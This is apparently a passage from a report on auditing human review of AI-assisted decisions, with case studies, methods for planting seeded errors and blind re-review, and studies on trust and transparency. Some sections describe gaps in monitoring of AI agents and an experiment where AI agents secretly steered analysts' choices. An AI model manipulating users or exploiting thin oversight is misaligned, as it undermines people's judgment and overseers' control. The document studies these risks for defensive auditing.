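English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence that might have helped a sub-postmaster, such as Fujitsu's fault reports.

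More than 500 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust. It also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, edit or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster knowing. Some insertions could look as if the sub-postmaster had made them. In one incident in 2007, staff corrected a foreign-currency entry and noted that it would be best not to tell the branch.

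The Post Office had publicly denied for years that anyone could change entries remotely. At trial, its expert argued that remote changes were too rare to account for the claimants' losses. That may be right arithmetically, and the judgment doesn't establish how many shortfalls came from remote changes and how many from bugs. But a prosecutor who used an entry to prove that a sub-postmaster had made a transaction needed to rule out both causes, and often did not rule out either. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, said the Post Office's insistence that the system was robust was like maintaining that the earth is flat.

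The logs that should have resolved the question were poor. Fujitsu kept records of staff with the most powerful access, but until 2015 these mostly showed when someone had logged on and off, not what they had changed.

Fujitsu did protect one part of the trail. It copied branch transactions into an archive and sealed the files with checksums (short codes that work much like hashes), which it checked again on retrieval. Its staff described the seals in witness statements for prosecutions. A matching seal was decent evidence that nobody had altered a file since it entered the archive, but it couldn't show whether a bug had duplicated a transaction, or an engineer had inserted one, before then.

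In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*, finding that the Post Office had not properly investigated or disclosed what it knew about Horizon's faults. A defendant who received a printout of her branch's transactions without the fault reports had an accurate copy of the data but not the evidence that the data was unreliable.

A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published its first report in July 2025. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*, he found that about 1,000 people had been prosecuted, that all but 50 to 60 of them were convicted, and that about 236 went to prison. Managers at the Post Office and Fujitsu "maintained a fiction" that Horizon's data was accurate, although Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs and Post Office officials should have known. The Post Office apologised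 unreservedly. The report covered the human impact and compensation, and Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* noted that a more substantial report was still to come.

The criminal investigation into those responsible is moving slowly. By May 2026, police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and collected eight million documents, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that this could take up to five years longer unless their staff doubled.

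A hash chain with outside copies would have exposed the remote changes that altered or deleted existing entries. But it would have accepted a transaction inserted through Horizon under a sub-postmaster's identity as a normal new entry. To catch that, Horizon would have needed each transaction to be signed with a key that only the branch held. Even then, a bug in the branch's own software could have produced an incorrect entry with a valid signature.

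### Draft One's missing drafts

Draft One is software from Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras. It uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft, fills in some blanks and signs the report. The draft corresponds to the recommendation in the benefits office example, and the officer corresponds to the reviewer.

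In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep the AI's original draft. It quoted an Axon product manager telling a roundtable, "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". The draft was lost once an officer pasted the text into another records system and closed the browser tab. A department could still tell that an officer had used the tool, but not which sentences the AI had written.

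Suppose an AI drafts a police report and the draft isn't kept. The final report says that the suspect reached for his waistband, but the video doesn't show it. The officer may have added that from memory, or the software may have misinterpreted something on the recording. If the officer says in court that the AI wrote it, nobody can check. The department also can't measure how much officers change the drafts, so it can't spot those who sign them unread. A tamper-evident log wouldn't help, because it would contain no draft to compare with the final report.

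The product manager explained that Axon wanted to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, but a defendant would presumably want to see a record that causes such problems. Axon also stresses that officers must review and approve each report and remain responsible for it. Its defenders could add that departments don't usually keep an officer's own rough drafts. The comparison is fair up to a point, but when an officer writes every draft, nobody needs the early ones to work out who wrote the report.

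California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI-written draft of a report for as long as they keep the final version. Each report must disclose that the officer used AI and carry the officer's signature confirming that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it worked from. Under the law, a draft is not the officer's own statement. This addresses part of the worry about disclosure, because a defence lawyer can't treat the software's mistake as the officer's earlier testimony.

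An investigator with both versions could see whether the waistband sentence came from the software. But if the officer left it unchanged, she wouldn't know whether he remembered the movement, checked the video or skimmed the page. SB 524 applies only in California, so police elsewhere may lawfully discard the drafts unless their state or department forbids it.

### Chinook's temporary spreadsheets

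Canada's immigration department built Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to help officers process visa and study permit applications faster. It takes data from the department's main case system and displays many applications in rows, so an officer doesn't have to open each file screen by screen. It can highlight risk indicators and offers standard refusal wording, which the officer can adapt and copy back into the case system.

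According to the department's evidence in a Federal Court case, *Ocran v Canada*, the decision and the officer's final notes afterwards went into the main system, while the spreadsheets and any working notes left in them were deleted. An applicant who asks for her file therefore gets the reasons for the refusal but not the spreadsheet the officer was looking at, so she can't tell which details were in the row or whether an indicator had marked her application as risky.

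The government replies that Chinook uses no artificial intelligence and contains no algorithm that makes decisions. It says officers decide each application themselves and that the main case system holds the official record. Deleting the spreadsheets also protects applicants' personal information, which would otherwise remain in thousands of extra files.

The first part of this reply matters because critics have sometimes described Chinook as an AI system that refuses visas. But a spreadsheet can still influence a decision by leaving information out, as the summary did in the warehouse case. Privacy is a good reason to delete the files eventually, but a weaker one for deleting them before the applicant has had a chance to challenge the refusal, particularly as the department could attach her row to her own file and delete the rest.

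Canadian courts have not treated the use of Chinook as a reason in itself to overturn a refusal. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant argued that Chinook had made the decision. The judge found that a visa officer had made it, and held that the court's task was to decide from the record if the decision was reasonable, whether or not software had helped to assemble the material. That is a standard approach to judicial review, but it depends on the record, which in a Chinook case doesn't include the screen the officer worked from.

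## How can an auditor test whether logged review catches errors?

An auditor can plant cases whose right answers she already knows, or have someone else decide a sample of logged cases again. Both methods add information the log lacks. Without it, she can't tell version A of the benefits office, where reviewers catch 90% of wrong recommendations, from version B, where they catch 13.6%, because reviewers in both versions approve 97% of all recommendations.

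### Design, implementation and operating effectiveness

To auditors, a "control" is any procedure meant to prevent or detect errors, including a reviewer's approval. They ask whether the control would catch errors if people followed it (design), whether the organisation has put it into practice (implementation) and whether it worked during the period under audit (operating effectiveness). These questions come from financial auditing. In the US, audits of companies' controls over financial reporting are governed by *AS 2201*, a standard from the audit regulator, the PCAOB. A legal commentary on Mondaq applies the same questions to human review of AI and warns that a highly documented process can still be ineffective.

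At the benefits office, the auditor could fault the design before opening the log, because reviewers have 2.7 minutes per case and the summary on their screen leaves out medical letters. The log is good evidence of implementation, since it shows whether someone clicked "approve" or "reject" before each letter went out. It can also reveal failures in operating effectiveness, such as R-112's unopened doctor's letter, but a log without such failures doesn't show that reviewers caught any errors.

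The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body for company auditors, advises that checking for a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness". Its guidance concerns financial reviews, in which a manager looks for figures that differ from what she expected and an auditor can examine how she investigated them and what she concluded. A benefits reviewer who approves a recommendation may leave no such record, so the auditor has to create the evidence herself. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on hidden risks in AI systems, similarly recommends explicit tests of reviewing power instead of claims that a human is in the loop.

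### Planting cases with known answers

An auditor can test reviewers with seeded cases, which have known right answers and which she puts into the queue unannounced. She could take an old claim that a referee settled on appeal, change the names and dates, attach a wrong recommendation to refuse the claim, and see whether the reviewer rejects that recommendation. The software would have to intercept the decision so that no letter went out.

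Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned similar suggestions for radar monitoring and industrial inspection. Many airports now use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the machine immediately shows whether the image was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without it.

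In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through. Screeners who found more of the fake items also did better in the covert tests. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly half as high again for each standard deviation increase in performance on the fakes. Seeded cases therefore seem to measure a real skill, at least in baggage screening. But screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the fakes, so a seeded catch rate may rank reviewers correctly and still make all of them look better than they are.

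*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the people who oversee AI agents inside AI companies by planting flaws across all of the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American regulators already require similar tests of airport screeners and clinical laboratories. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Even reviewers who caught every flaw in the transcripts they read would miss flaws in the ones they never received.

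An auditor at the benefits office would face the same choice of where to plant a case. If she puts it straight into a reviewer's queue, she tests the reviewer. If she submits it as a new claim, she also tests whether the software sends it to a reviewer. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the wrong recommendations that reach them, but 40% of wrong recommendations go out automatically under a standing rule. The whole process then catches 54% of wrong recommendations.

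### Anthropic's planted command

The Claude Code experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands was a large seeded test. Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

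Only 143 testers rejected the command. Treating all 1,053 as a random sample of similar people gives a 95% confidence interval of:

0.136 ± 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053) = 11.5% to 15.7%

Bad luck in the sample therefore can't explain such a low figure. We can be much less sure that people at work would behave like the testers, who had no code of their own to lose and may in some cases have wanted to finish quickly. Anthropic also had its automated check to promote, although the vendor recorded the testers' decisions. Anthropic didn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so we can't calculate their sensitivity.

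The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who clicked fastest may have been more likely both to reach 50 prompts and to miss the command, which would account for part of the drop. An auditor could separate these explanations by planting several cases for each reviewer at different times of day.

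Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same 1,053 commands. The check blocked 937 and let 116 through. Testers rejected only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the check blocked. The commands that the check let through were apparently harder for people to catch too. When an organisation puts human reviewers behind an automated filter, the reviewers may therefore do worst on the errors that the filter misses. An auditor should include seeded errors of this kind. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has published such a test of the reviewers behind AI companies' monitors.

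### How many seeded cases?

If reviewers miss a share m of wrong recommendations, their chance of catching all n errors that an auditor plants is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a 5% miss rate, they would catch all 59 planted errors only 4.8% of the time. So if they do catch all 59, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of similar errors. A test with one miss needs 93 planted errors to support the same conclusion. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 planted errors and no misses.

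The auditor should decide what she wants to know before she chooses the number of test cases. Version A's careful reviewers miss one error in ten, so they would almost certainly fail the 59-case test, with about a 0.2% chance of catching every error. Telling version A from version B takes far fewer cases. Out of 20, A's reviewers would catch about 18 and B's about three. Estimating A's catch rate to within about four percentage points would take around 200 cases.

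At 2.7 minutes each, 59 cases would take less than three hours of reviewers' time, though writing convincing ones would probably take much longer. The cases also need to contain different kinds of error. If all 59 involve a missing doctor's letter, a perfect score wouldn't show whether reviewers catch wrongly calculated earnings. The auditor can copy the kinds of mistake found on appeal, but she should also include some that are rarely appealed, such as wrongful grants.

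She also needs seeded cases in which the recommendation is right. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms because the airport's system kept only total counts of rejected bags, and many of those bags contained items such as oversized bottles of liquid. Airports can avoid this problem by showing screeners complete stored images of both harmless and dangerous bags.

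### Rare errors and recognisable tests

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the target prevalence effect, and airports use fake threats partly to counter it. The effect also complicates an audit. In version A of the office, 300 of the 10,000 monthly recommendations are wrong. Adding 59 seeded errors would hardly change how often reviewers met one, but at the airport's rate of 2.9% the auditor would add 290 and almost double the number of errors in the queue. Reviewers might become more alert and catch more of the real errors. That would be good for claimants, but the measured catch rate would then be higher than the office's normal rate. Seeding errors at a low, steady rate throughout the year avoids this.

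Seeded cases are less useful if reviewers can recognise them. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. At the airport they studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but they still couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned the images. Reviewers might recognise a fake benefit claim because the employer doesn't exist or the case number is out of sequence. The auditor could check by asking reviewers to pick out the seeded cases from last week's work. If they do no better than chance, the seeded cases are realistic enough.

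With instant feedback, a screener who learns that a suspicious image wasn't a test may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. The benefits office could instead hold back the answers until the end of the week, when the reviewer could go through her mistakes with a colleague.

Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded tests to overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The airport results fit that view. Anthropic's experiment could instead understate detection, since its testers had little at stake. An office that puts test cases in its ordinary queue avoids at least the problem of low stakes.

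### Judging individual reviewers

A group's catch rate can be accurate even when each member's rate is mostly noise. Suppose reviewer R-112 catches 80% of errors in the long run. On ten seeded cases, she has about a one in eight chance of catching six or fewer. A manager who sent her for retraining for that score would be punishing her for bad luck.

Psychologists measure this problem with reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. Buser and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 0.7 for a first indication and 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person. At the airport they studied, reaching 0.7 took an average of 125 images per screener in a half-year, 0.8 took 214, and 0.9 took 481. The number of images needed rose as the average score approached perfect, because the differences between screeners shrank.

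If the airport's figures applied to the benefits office, its three reviewers would need 642 seeded cases between them in six months, or about 1% of their work. This is manageable only because they each rush through more than 3,000 cases a month. An office with 20 reviewers and the same number of claims would need 4,280, about 7% of the work, so the better-staffed office would find it harder to judge individuals. (The real requirement would depend on how much the reviewers differ and how hard the cases are.)

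*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends allowing for how hard each item is to see, which depends on its angle and what else is in the bag. Without this adjustment, a benefits reviewer who happened to get the longest files could look careless.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on how people and AI models check each other's software, suggests comparing override rates with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing. This inference is sound over thousands of cases but unfair over 50, because at version A's error rate of 3%, about one in five batches of 50 would contain no wrong recommendations.

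The office should therefore tell reviewers that it seeds cases, leave a few bad results out of their appraisals, and use the scores first to find errors that the whole group misses. If all three reviewers overlook medical letters, the summary is the most likely cause.

### Blind re-review

In blind re-review, a second person decides a logged case without seeing the AI system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The method uses real cases, so the auditor doesn't have to invent realistic errors.

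For the warehouse claim, the auditor would give the second caseworker the application, the employer's statement and the doctor's letter as they stood on 19 May, without the refusal letter or anything that arrived later. The second caseworker would then decide whether to grant or refuse the claim. If they granted it, the disagreement might reflect an error.

Some recent evidence supports hiding the recommendation. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 experienced analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The researchers secretly instructed each agent to favour one of two reasonable options in each of four decisions about method. Analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed 60%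 of their choices when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% when it agreed.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends having reviewers record a judgment before they see the machine's answer. Given the analysts' results, the office should keep that first judgment even if the reviewer later changes it. The experiment covered only one task. According to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*, the agents were deliberately pushing a position, so an ordinary recommendation may have less influence.

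In a random sample of 200 approvals from the month's log, the auditor should expect about 0.6 wrong ones in version A and 27 in version B. But re-reviewers also make mistakes, and the table assumes that they get 5% of cases wrong and that their mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewers'.

| Among 200 random approvals | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 0.6 | 27 |
| Wrong approvals that the re-reviewer disputes | 0.6 | 25 |
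| Right approvals that the re-reviewer disputes by mistake | 10 | 9 |
| Total disagreements | 11 | 34 |

If the auditor counted every disagreement as an error, she would report that more than 5% of version A's approvals were wrong, when the true figure is 0.3%. She can correct for this if she knows the re-reviewers' error rate, r, perhaps from giving them seeded cases. With d as the share of cases in which they disagree, the share of approvals that were wrong is:

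(d − r) ÷ (1 − 2r)

In version B, d is 17% and r is 5%, which gives 13.3%, or 27 wrong approvals in 200. It is safer to have a third person decide the disputed cases without knowing who made which decision. That would add only 11 decisions in version A and 34 in version B, and the office would also learn which claimants it needs to pay.

Neither method finds errors that both reviewers make. If everyone in the office believes that a resignation always rules out benefit, the second caseworker will refuse the warehouse claim too, and the audit will count the first caseworker's approval as correct. The auditor should choose some re-reviewers from outside the office, such as former appeal referees.

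An auditor can estimate the catch rate by re-reviewing overrides as well as approvals. The approval rate alone isn't enough because it gives one equation with three unknowns. In version B, she would estimate from the approvals that about 1,296 errors were missed across the month. If she also re-reviewed 100 of the 298 overrides, she would expect to find about 68 justified, which suggests that about 204 errors were caught. The estimated catch rate is then 204 out of 1,500, or 13.6%.

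Blind re-review measures the catch rate less precisely when errors are rare. If the auditor finds no wrong approvals among version A's 200, she can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1.5%, but that still allows for about 144 missed errors in the month. Since reviewers caught 270, the catch rate could be as low as 65%. Seeded cases would give a precise estimate much faster, because the auditor can make every one of them an error. However, re-review shows which errors the AI system really makes.

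It also takes up a lot of the reviewers' time. At 20 minutes a case, 200 decisions take 67 hours, or 15% of their monthly total, so the office might do this only once or twice a year.

### Do overseers catch discriminatory recommendations?

Discrimination is hard to find case by case. A recommendation to turn down one woman may look defensible even if the system turns down women more often than equally qualified men. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would resist such a system. Most of the team worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

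First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The researchers used the results to train systems to predict who would do well. The "generic" systems, which used gender and nationality among other facts, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality.

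Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring them or lending to them. They earned more if the people they chose did more sums or repaid more money. Some decided alone, some saw the fair system's grades and some saw the generic system's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

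The warning made little difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair system showed no gender bias, and those with the generic system discriminated against women. The fair system didn't remove nationality bias.

The professionals often overrode the systems, however. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. A log of these choices would have shown frequent overrides, which might have reassured an auditor. But the professionals overrode the discriminatory system about as often as the fair one, and their overrides partly reflected their own preferences about gender and nationality.

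The experiment is a limited test of oversight. Most participants would have earned more by always following either system, so they had a financial reason to accept its bias, and nobody had asked them to look for discrimination. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own views on fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether they had been right. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems fair for overseers without such guidance, but trained reviewers clearly told to look for bias might do better.

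HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar result from an experiment by University of Washington researchers. They asked people to pick three of five job candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. Participants chose first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions, and their choices tended to mirror the bias.

Overseers sometimes succeed, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did. But in one experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice, according to an article in The Parliament Magazine that calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that controlled studies use mostly artificial verification tasks and indirect measures. An office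 therefore can't assume that its own reviewers would perform as the participants did.

The auditor could test reviewers for bias by planting matched pairs of claims. She would make two copies of a claim with the same wrong recommendation, change only the claimant's name, for example from Gary to Fatima, and send them to different reviewers. If reviewers correct the error more often for names like Gary, the review is adding bias or failing to remove it. She would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 90% and 80%.

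### An audit, in order

Each step depends on the ones before it. A random sample from an incomplete log could miss the worst decisions, and an interview is more useful once the auditor knows what went wrong.

1. Check completeness. The auditor compares the letters the office sent with the decisions in the log, and draws her later samples from the letters. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, observes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers.

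2. Check integrity. She compares the log's hashes with copies from outside the office. She should do this before announcing which cases she wants, so that nobody has a chance to tidy those entries first.

3. Draw a random sample. She picks the cases herself, sends them for blind re-review, and only then reads their log entries. If the wrong approvals mostly have unopened documents, she has a likely cause. If reviewers opened everything and still got the cases wrong, they may need training on the rules more than extra time.

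4. Plant seeded cases. The re-review will have shown her which errors the system makes, so she can now write realistic ones. She should plant them over several weeks, at different hours, and include correct recommendations.

5. Follow up outcomes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record when someone discovers each defect, how severe it is and what kind of human review the work had received. The benefits office could do the same with appeals and overpayments. Since most refused claimants never appeal, the auditor could also ring a random 50 of them and ask whether the office had missed anything. A mistake that costs someone a few pounds should count for less than one that leaves her without an income.

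6. Interview reviewers and managers. The Center for Audit Quality warns that asking management is not sufficient on its own. Reviewers' accounts of their own independence are weak evidence too. In Anthropic's experiment, 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in explaining their choices and only 15% credited it, while 52% thought the final recommendation mostly reflected their own judgment. The auditor will learn more by asking about working conditions: what happens to people who override often, which cases they dread, and why nobody opens the doctors' letters. It may turn out that a scanned letter takes two minutes to load.

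## Does letting people see the log raise their trust?

There seems to be no direct evidence that showing people a decision log raises their trust. In related experiments, seeing more of how a decision was made sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it. Some participants also relied more on an AI system's advice when they had good reason to rely on it less. So it matters whether a visible log gives readers good reason to trust the office that keeps it.

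### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor* (2009) that trust is valuable to those who place it only if the people and institutions they trust deserve it. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, give the example of Bernie Madoff, who cheated investors out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. His investors already trusted him, and more trust would only have increased their losses. People can also be wrong to withhold trust, as when parents who distrusted the measles vaccine left their children exposed to the disease.

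Surveys of trust don't show who deserves it. In a 2007 British poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. To decide whether to believe a particular doctor, a patient needs evidence of that doctor's honesty, reliability, competence and motives, which these figures don't provide. Likewise, a poll in which 80% of claimants said they trusted the benefits office wouldn't show that anyone there reads doctors' letters.

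O'Neill thinks accountability systems have two purposes, which may need different evidence. They give professionals a reason to behave well, and they help outsiders judge whom to trust. Medical consent forms can fail at the second. The patient's signature protects the doctor from liability, but many patients can't understand the form, and they may trust the doctor less than if they had heard a short, honest explanation. A full log entry could fail the warehouse claimant in the same way, because the claimant probably can't use a detail like "prompt version 14", even though an auditor can.

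O'Neill also observes that trust in public institutions generally fell during the 20 or 30 years when accountability grew stricter. This is weak evidence that accountability reduces trust, because many other things changed in those years and, as she accepts, some institutions had behaved badly.

The people who might see a decision log judge different things. Reviewers have to decide how far to rely on the AI system, while a claimant wants to know whether to believe one decision. The public judges the whole office, usually from summaries. A professional auditor has to decide whether to believe the log itself, but she can demand other records and run tests. The results of an experiment on one of these groups may therefore not apply to the others.

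### The missing experiment

A direct test would be fairly simple. The benefits office could include log entries with the refusal letters of a randomly chosen half of the claimants it refuses, then ask all the refused claimants how much they trust the decision. No one appears to have published such an experiment, though one may exist, since the relevant research is spread across computing, psychology and public administration.

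*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) comes close to testing this. Its participants rated an adviser who was helping a student choose courses. In some versions an AI tool flagged invalid choices, and in others the adviser found them by checking a rule book. Participants could see errors come to light during the session, but they did not read a record of many past decisions.

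A good experiment would vary both the quality of the reviews and whether people could see the log. The table uses invented results to show why.

| What claimants see | Trust an office with careful reviewers | Trust an office with careless reviewers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A list of human approvals | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The result of an independent test | 80% | 20% | 50% |

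Seeing the list of approvals raises people's trust in the careless office as much as in the careful one. The test result leaves average trust unchanged, but it leads far more people to trust the careful office. A researcher who looked only at the average would therefore recommend the list, even though it doesn't help people tell the two offices apart.

The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments in which researchers varied explanations, disclosures or human involvement, and from a public database of decisions.

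### Reviewers who see the AI's reasoning

For *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) paid 752 people online to act as hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, participants made an initial decision, saw an AI system's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw brief or extensive reasoning.

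In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the last 20, participants also had a rating for "personality fit", which carried more weight than either of the others in the formula that set the right answer. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
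|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy with the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The additional agreement in the first half was probably sensible, because Chen and colleagues had designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people with the same information. With the extra rating, for personality fit, people could do better than the AI. Yet those who saw extensive reasoning disagreed with the AI about a fifth less often than those who saw none. The reasoning seems to have persuaded them even though it couldn't account for personality fit.

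The bottom row of the table slightly overstates the harm. It compares the second half with the first, and people who saw reasoning had less room to improve because they did a little better in the first half. The participants were also members of the public applying an artificial formula. Experienced reviewers may be harder to persuade, or easier if the reasoning uses their jargon.

A log of the AI's past mistakes could have the opposite effect, since it would show reviewers when to be suspicious. But the result suggests a risk for any office that displays the system's reasoning next to each case. A reviewer who has read the doctor's letter knows something that the summary leaves out, much like the participants who could see personality fit. A fluent argument for refusal might lead her to give the letter too little weight.

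People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 software developers an AI system's recommendations to accept or reject real code changes. The first version gave only the recommendation, the second added review comments, and the third also marked the lines of code that mattered most. Developers trusted the third version most, rating it 3.99 out of 5, but they followed the second most often, 89.22% of the time. Gao and colleagues suggest that more explanation may prompt developers to question the advice. The study is small, and the 89.22% may be based on as few as 102 decisions, so the finding needs replicating. It's still a reason to measure reviewers' behaviour as well as their stated trust.

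### People who receive the decision

The best-known experiment on how much to tell people is René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016). It gave 103 students on an online course marks that software had calculated from their classmates' assessments. Some students saw only their mark, some also read how the software corrected for biased marking, and a third group read that explanation and saw the raw marks too. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the process less, unless they had read the explanation without seeing the raw marks.

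A refused claimant is in a similar position to a disappointed student. A paragraph on how the office reached its decision might reassure her, while the full 14-field log entry might not. But the students had only a course mark at stake, and a claimant who has lost her income may want every detail she can get.

Experiments on government transparency also give mixed results. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), ran similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea.

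A later study, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), tested situations closer to that of the benefits office. Participants read about a refused visa or a case of suspected welfare fraud in which an algorithm had played a part. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, and some of the gain extended to the official involved, though results differed between the two scenarios. If the same pattern holds for logs, telling a claimant that the log is open to inspection would raise her trust less than explaining why she was refused.

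A visible log also reveals that the office used AI, which could itself reduce trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, managers, investment funds and others. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed their use of AI than in those who didn't. Trust fell further when a third party exposed it, so not disclosing it is risky too. The EU's AI Act will also limit nondisclosure, since, as Brandes notes, it gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role.

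Such a loss of trust may be reasonable. The warehouse claimant may have imagined an official reading her file from the beginning. When she learns that software recommended the refusal, she has a reason to ask what the official added. Her suspicion would be justified if the office's reviewers miss most errors, but unfair if they are careful.

### Does it help to say that a human checked?

Telling claimants that "a member of staff reviewed this decision" may not reassure them. Yurrita and colleagues tested something similar in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), asking 267 people about loan decisions while varying the explanations, the amount of human oversight and the opportunity to contest the result. Explanations improved people's views of the information they got, and the chance to contest improved their views of the procedure. There was no evidence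 that human oversight made a difference, although an experiment of this size could miss a small effect.

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier research that human oversight alone may not make a decision seem fairer. That would be a reasonable reaction at the benefits office, where the sentence about staff review would be technically true of every decision that R-112 approved without opening the file. A claimant gains more from a working right of appeal because she can use it even if the first review was poor.

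People also judge fairness partly by whether the decision favors them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) told online workers that an algorithm had processed their work history and either passed or failed them for a special qualification. It also varied the algorithm's bias, how open its developers were, and how far people were involved in creating and using it. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it passed them, and the result affected their ratings more than hearing that the algorithm was biased against some groups. An office that surveys only refused claimants, the people most likely to ask for their log entries, should therefore expect low fairness ratings even if its reviewers are excellent.

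The public may also prefer statistics that are easy to understand. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a research review, cites several studies in which people favoured simple definitions of fairness, such as equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Definitions that compare error rates may be too complex for most readers. An office could look fair by publishing equal grant rates for men and women even if its reviewers missed twice as many mistakes in women's cases.

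### The EU's public database

The EU's DSA Transparency Database is probably the world's largest collection of records of individual decisions. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform that removes or restricts someone's post or account must give that person a "statement of reasons". Platforms also send each statement, without personal data, to the database, where anyone can read it. The European Commission counted about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in the 180 days to early September 2026.

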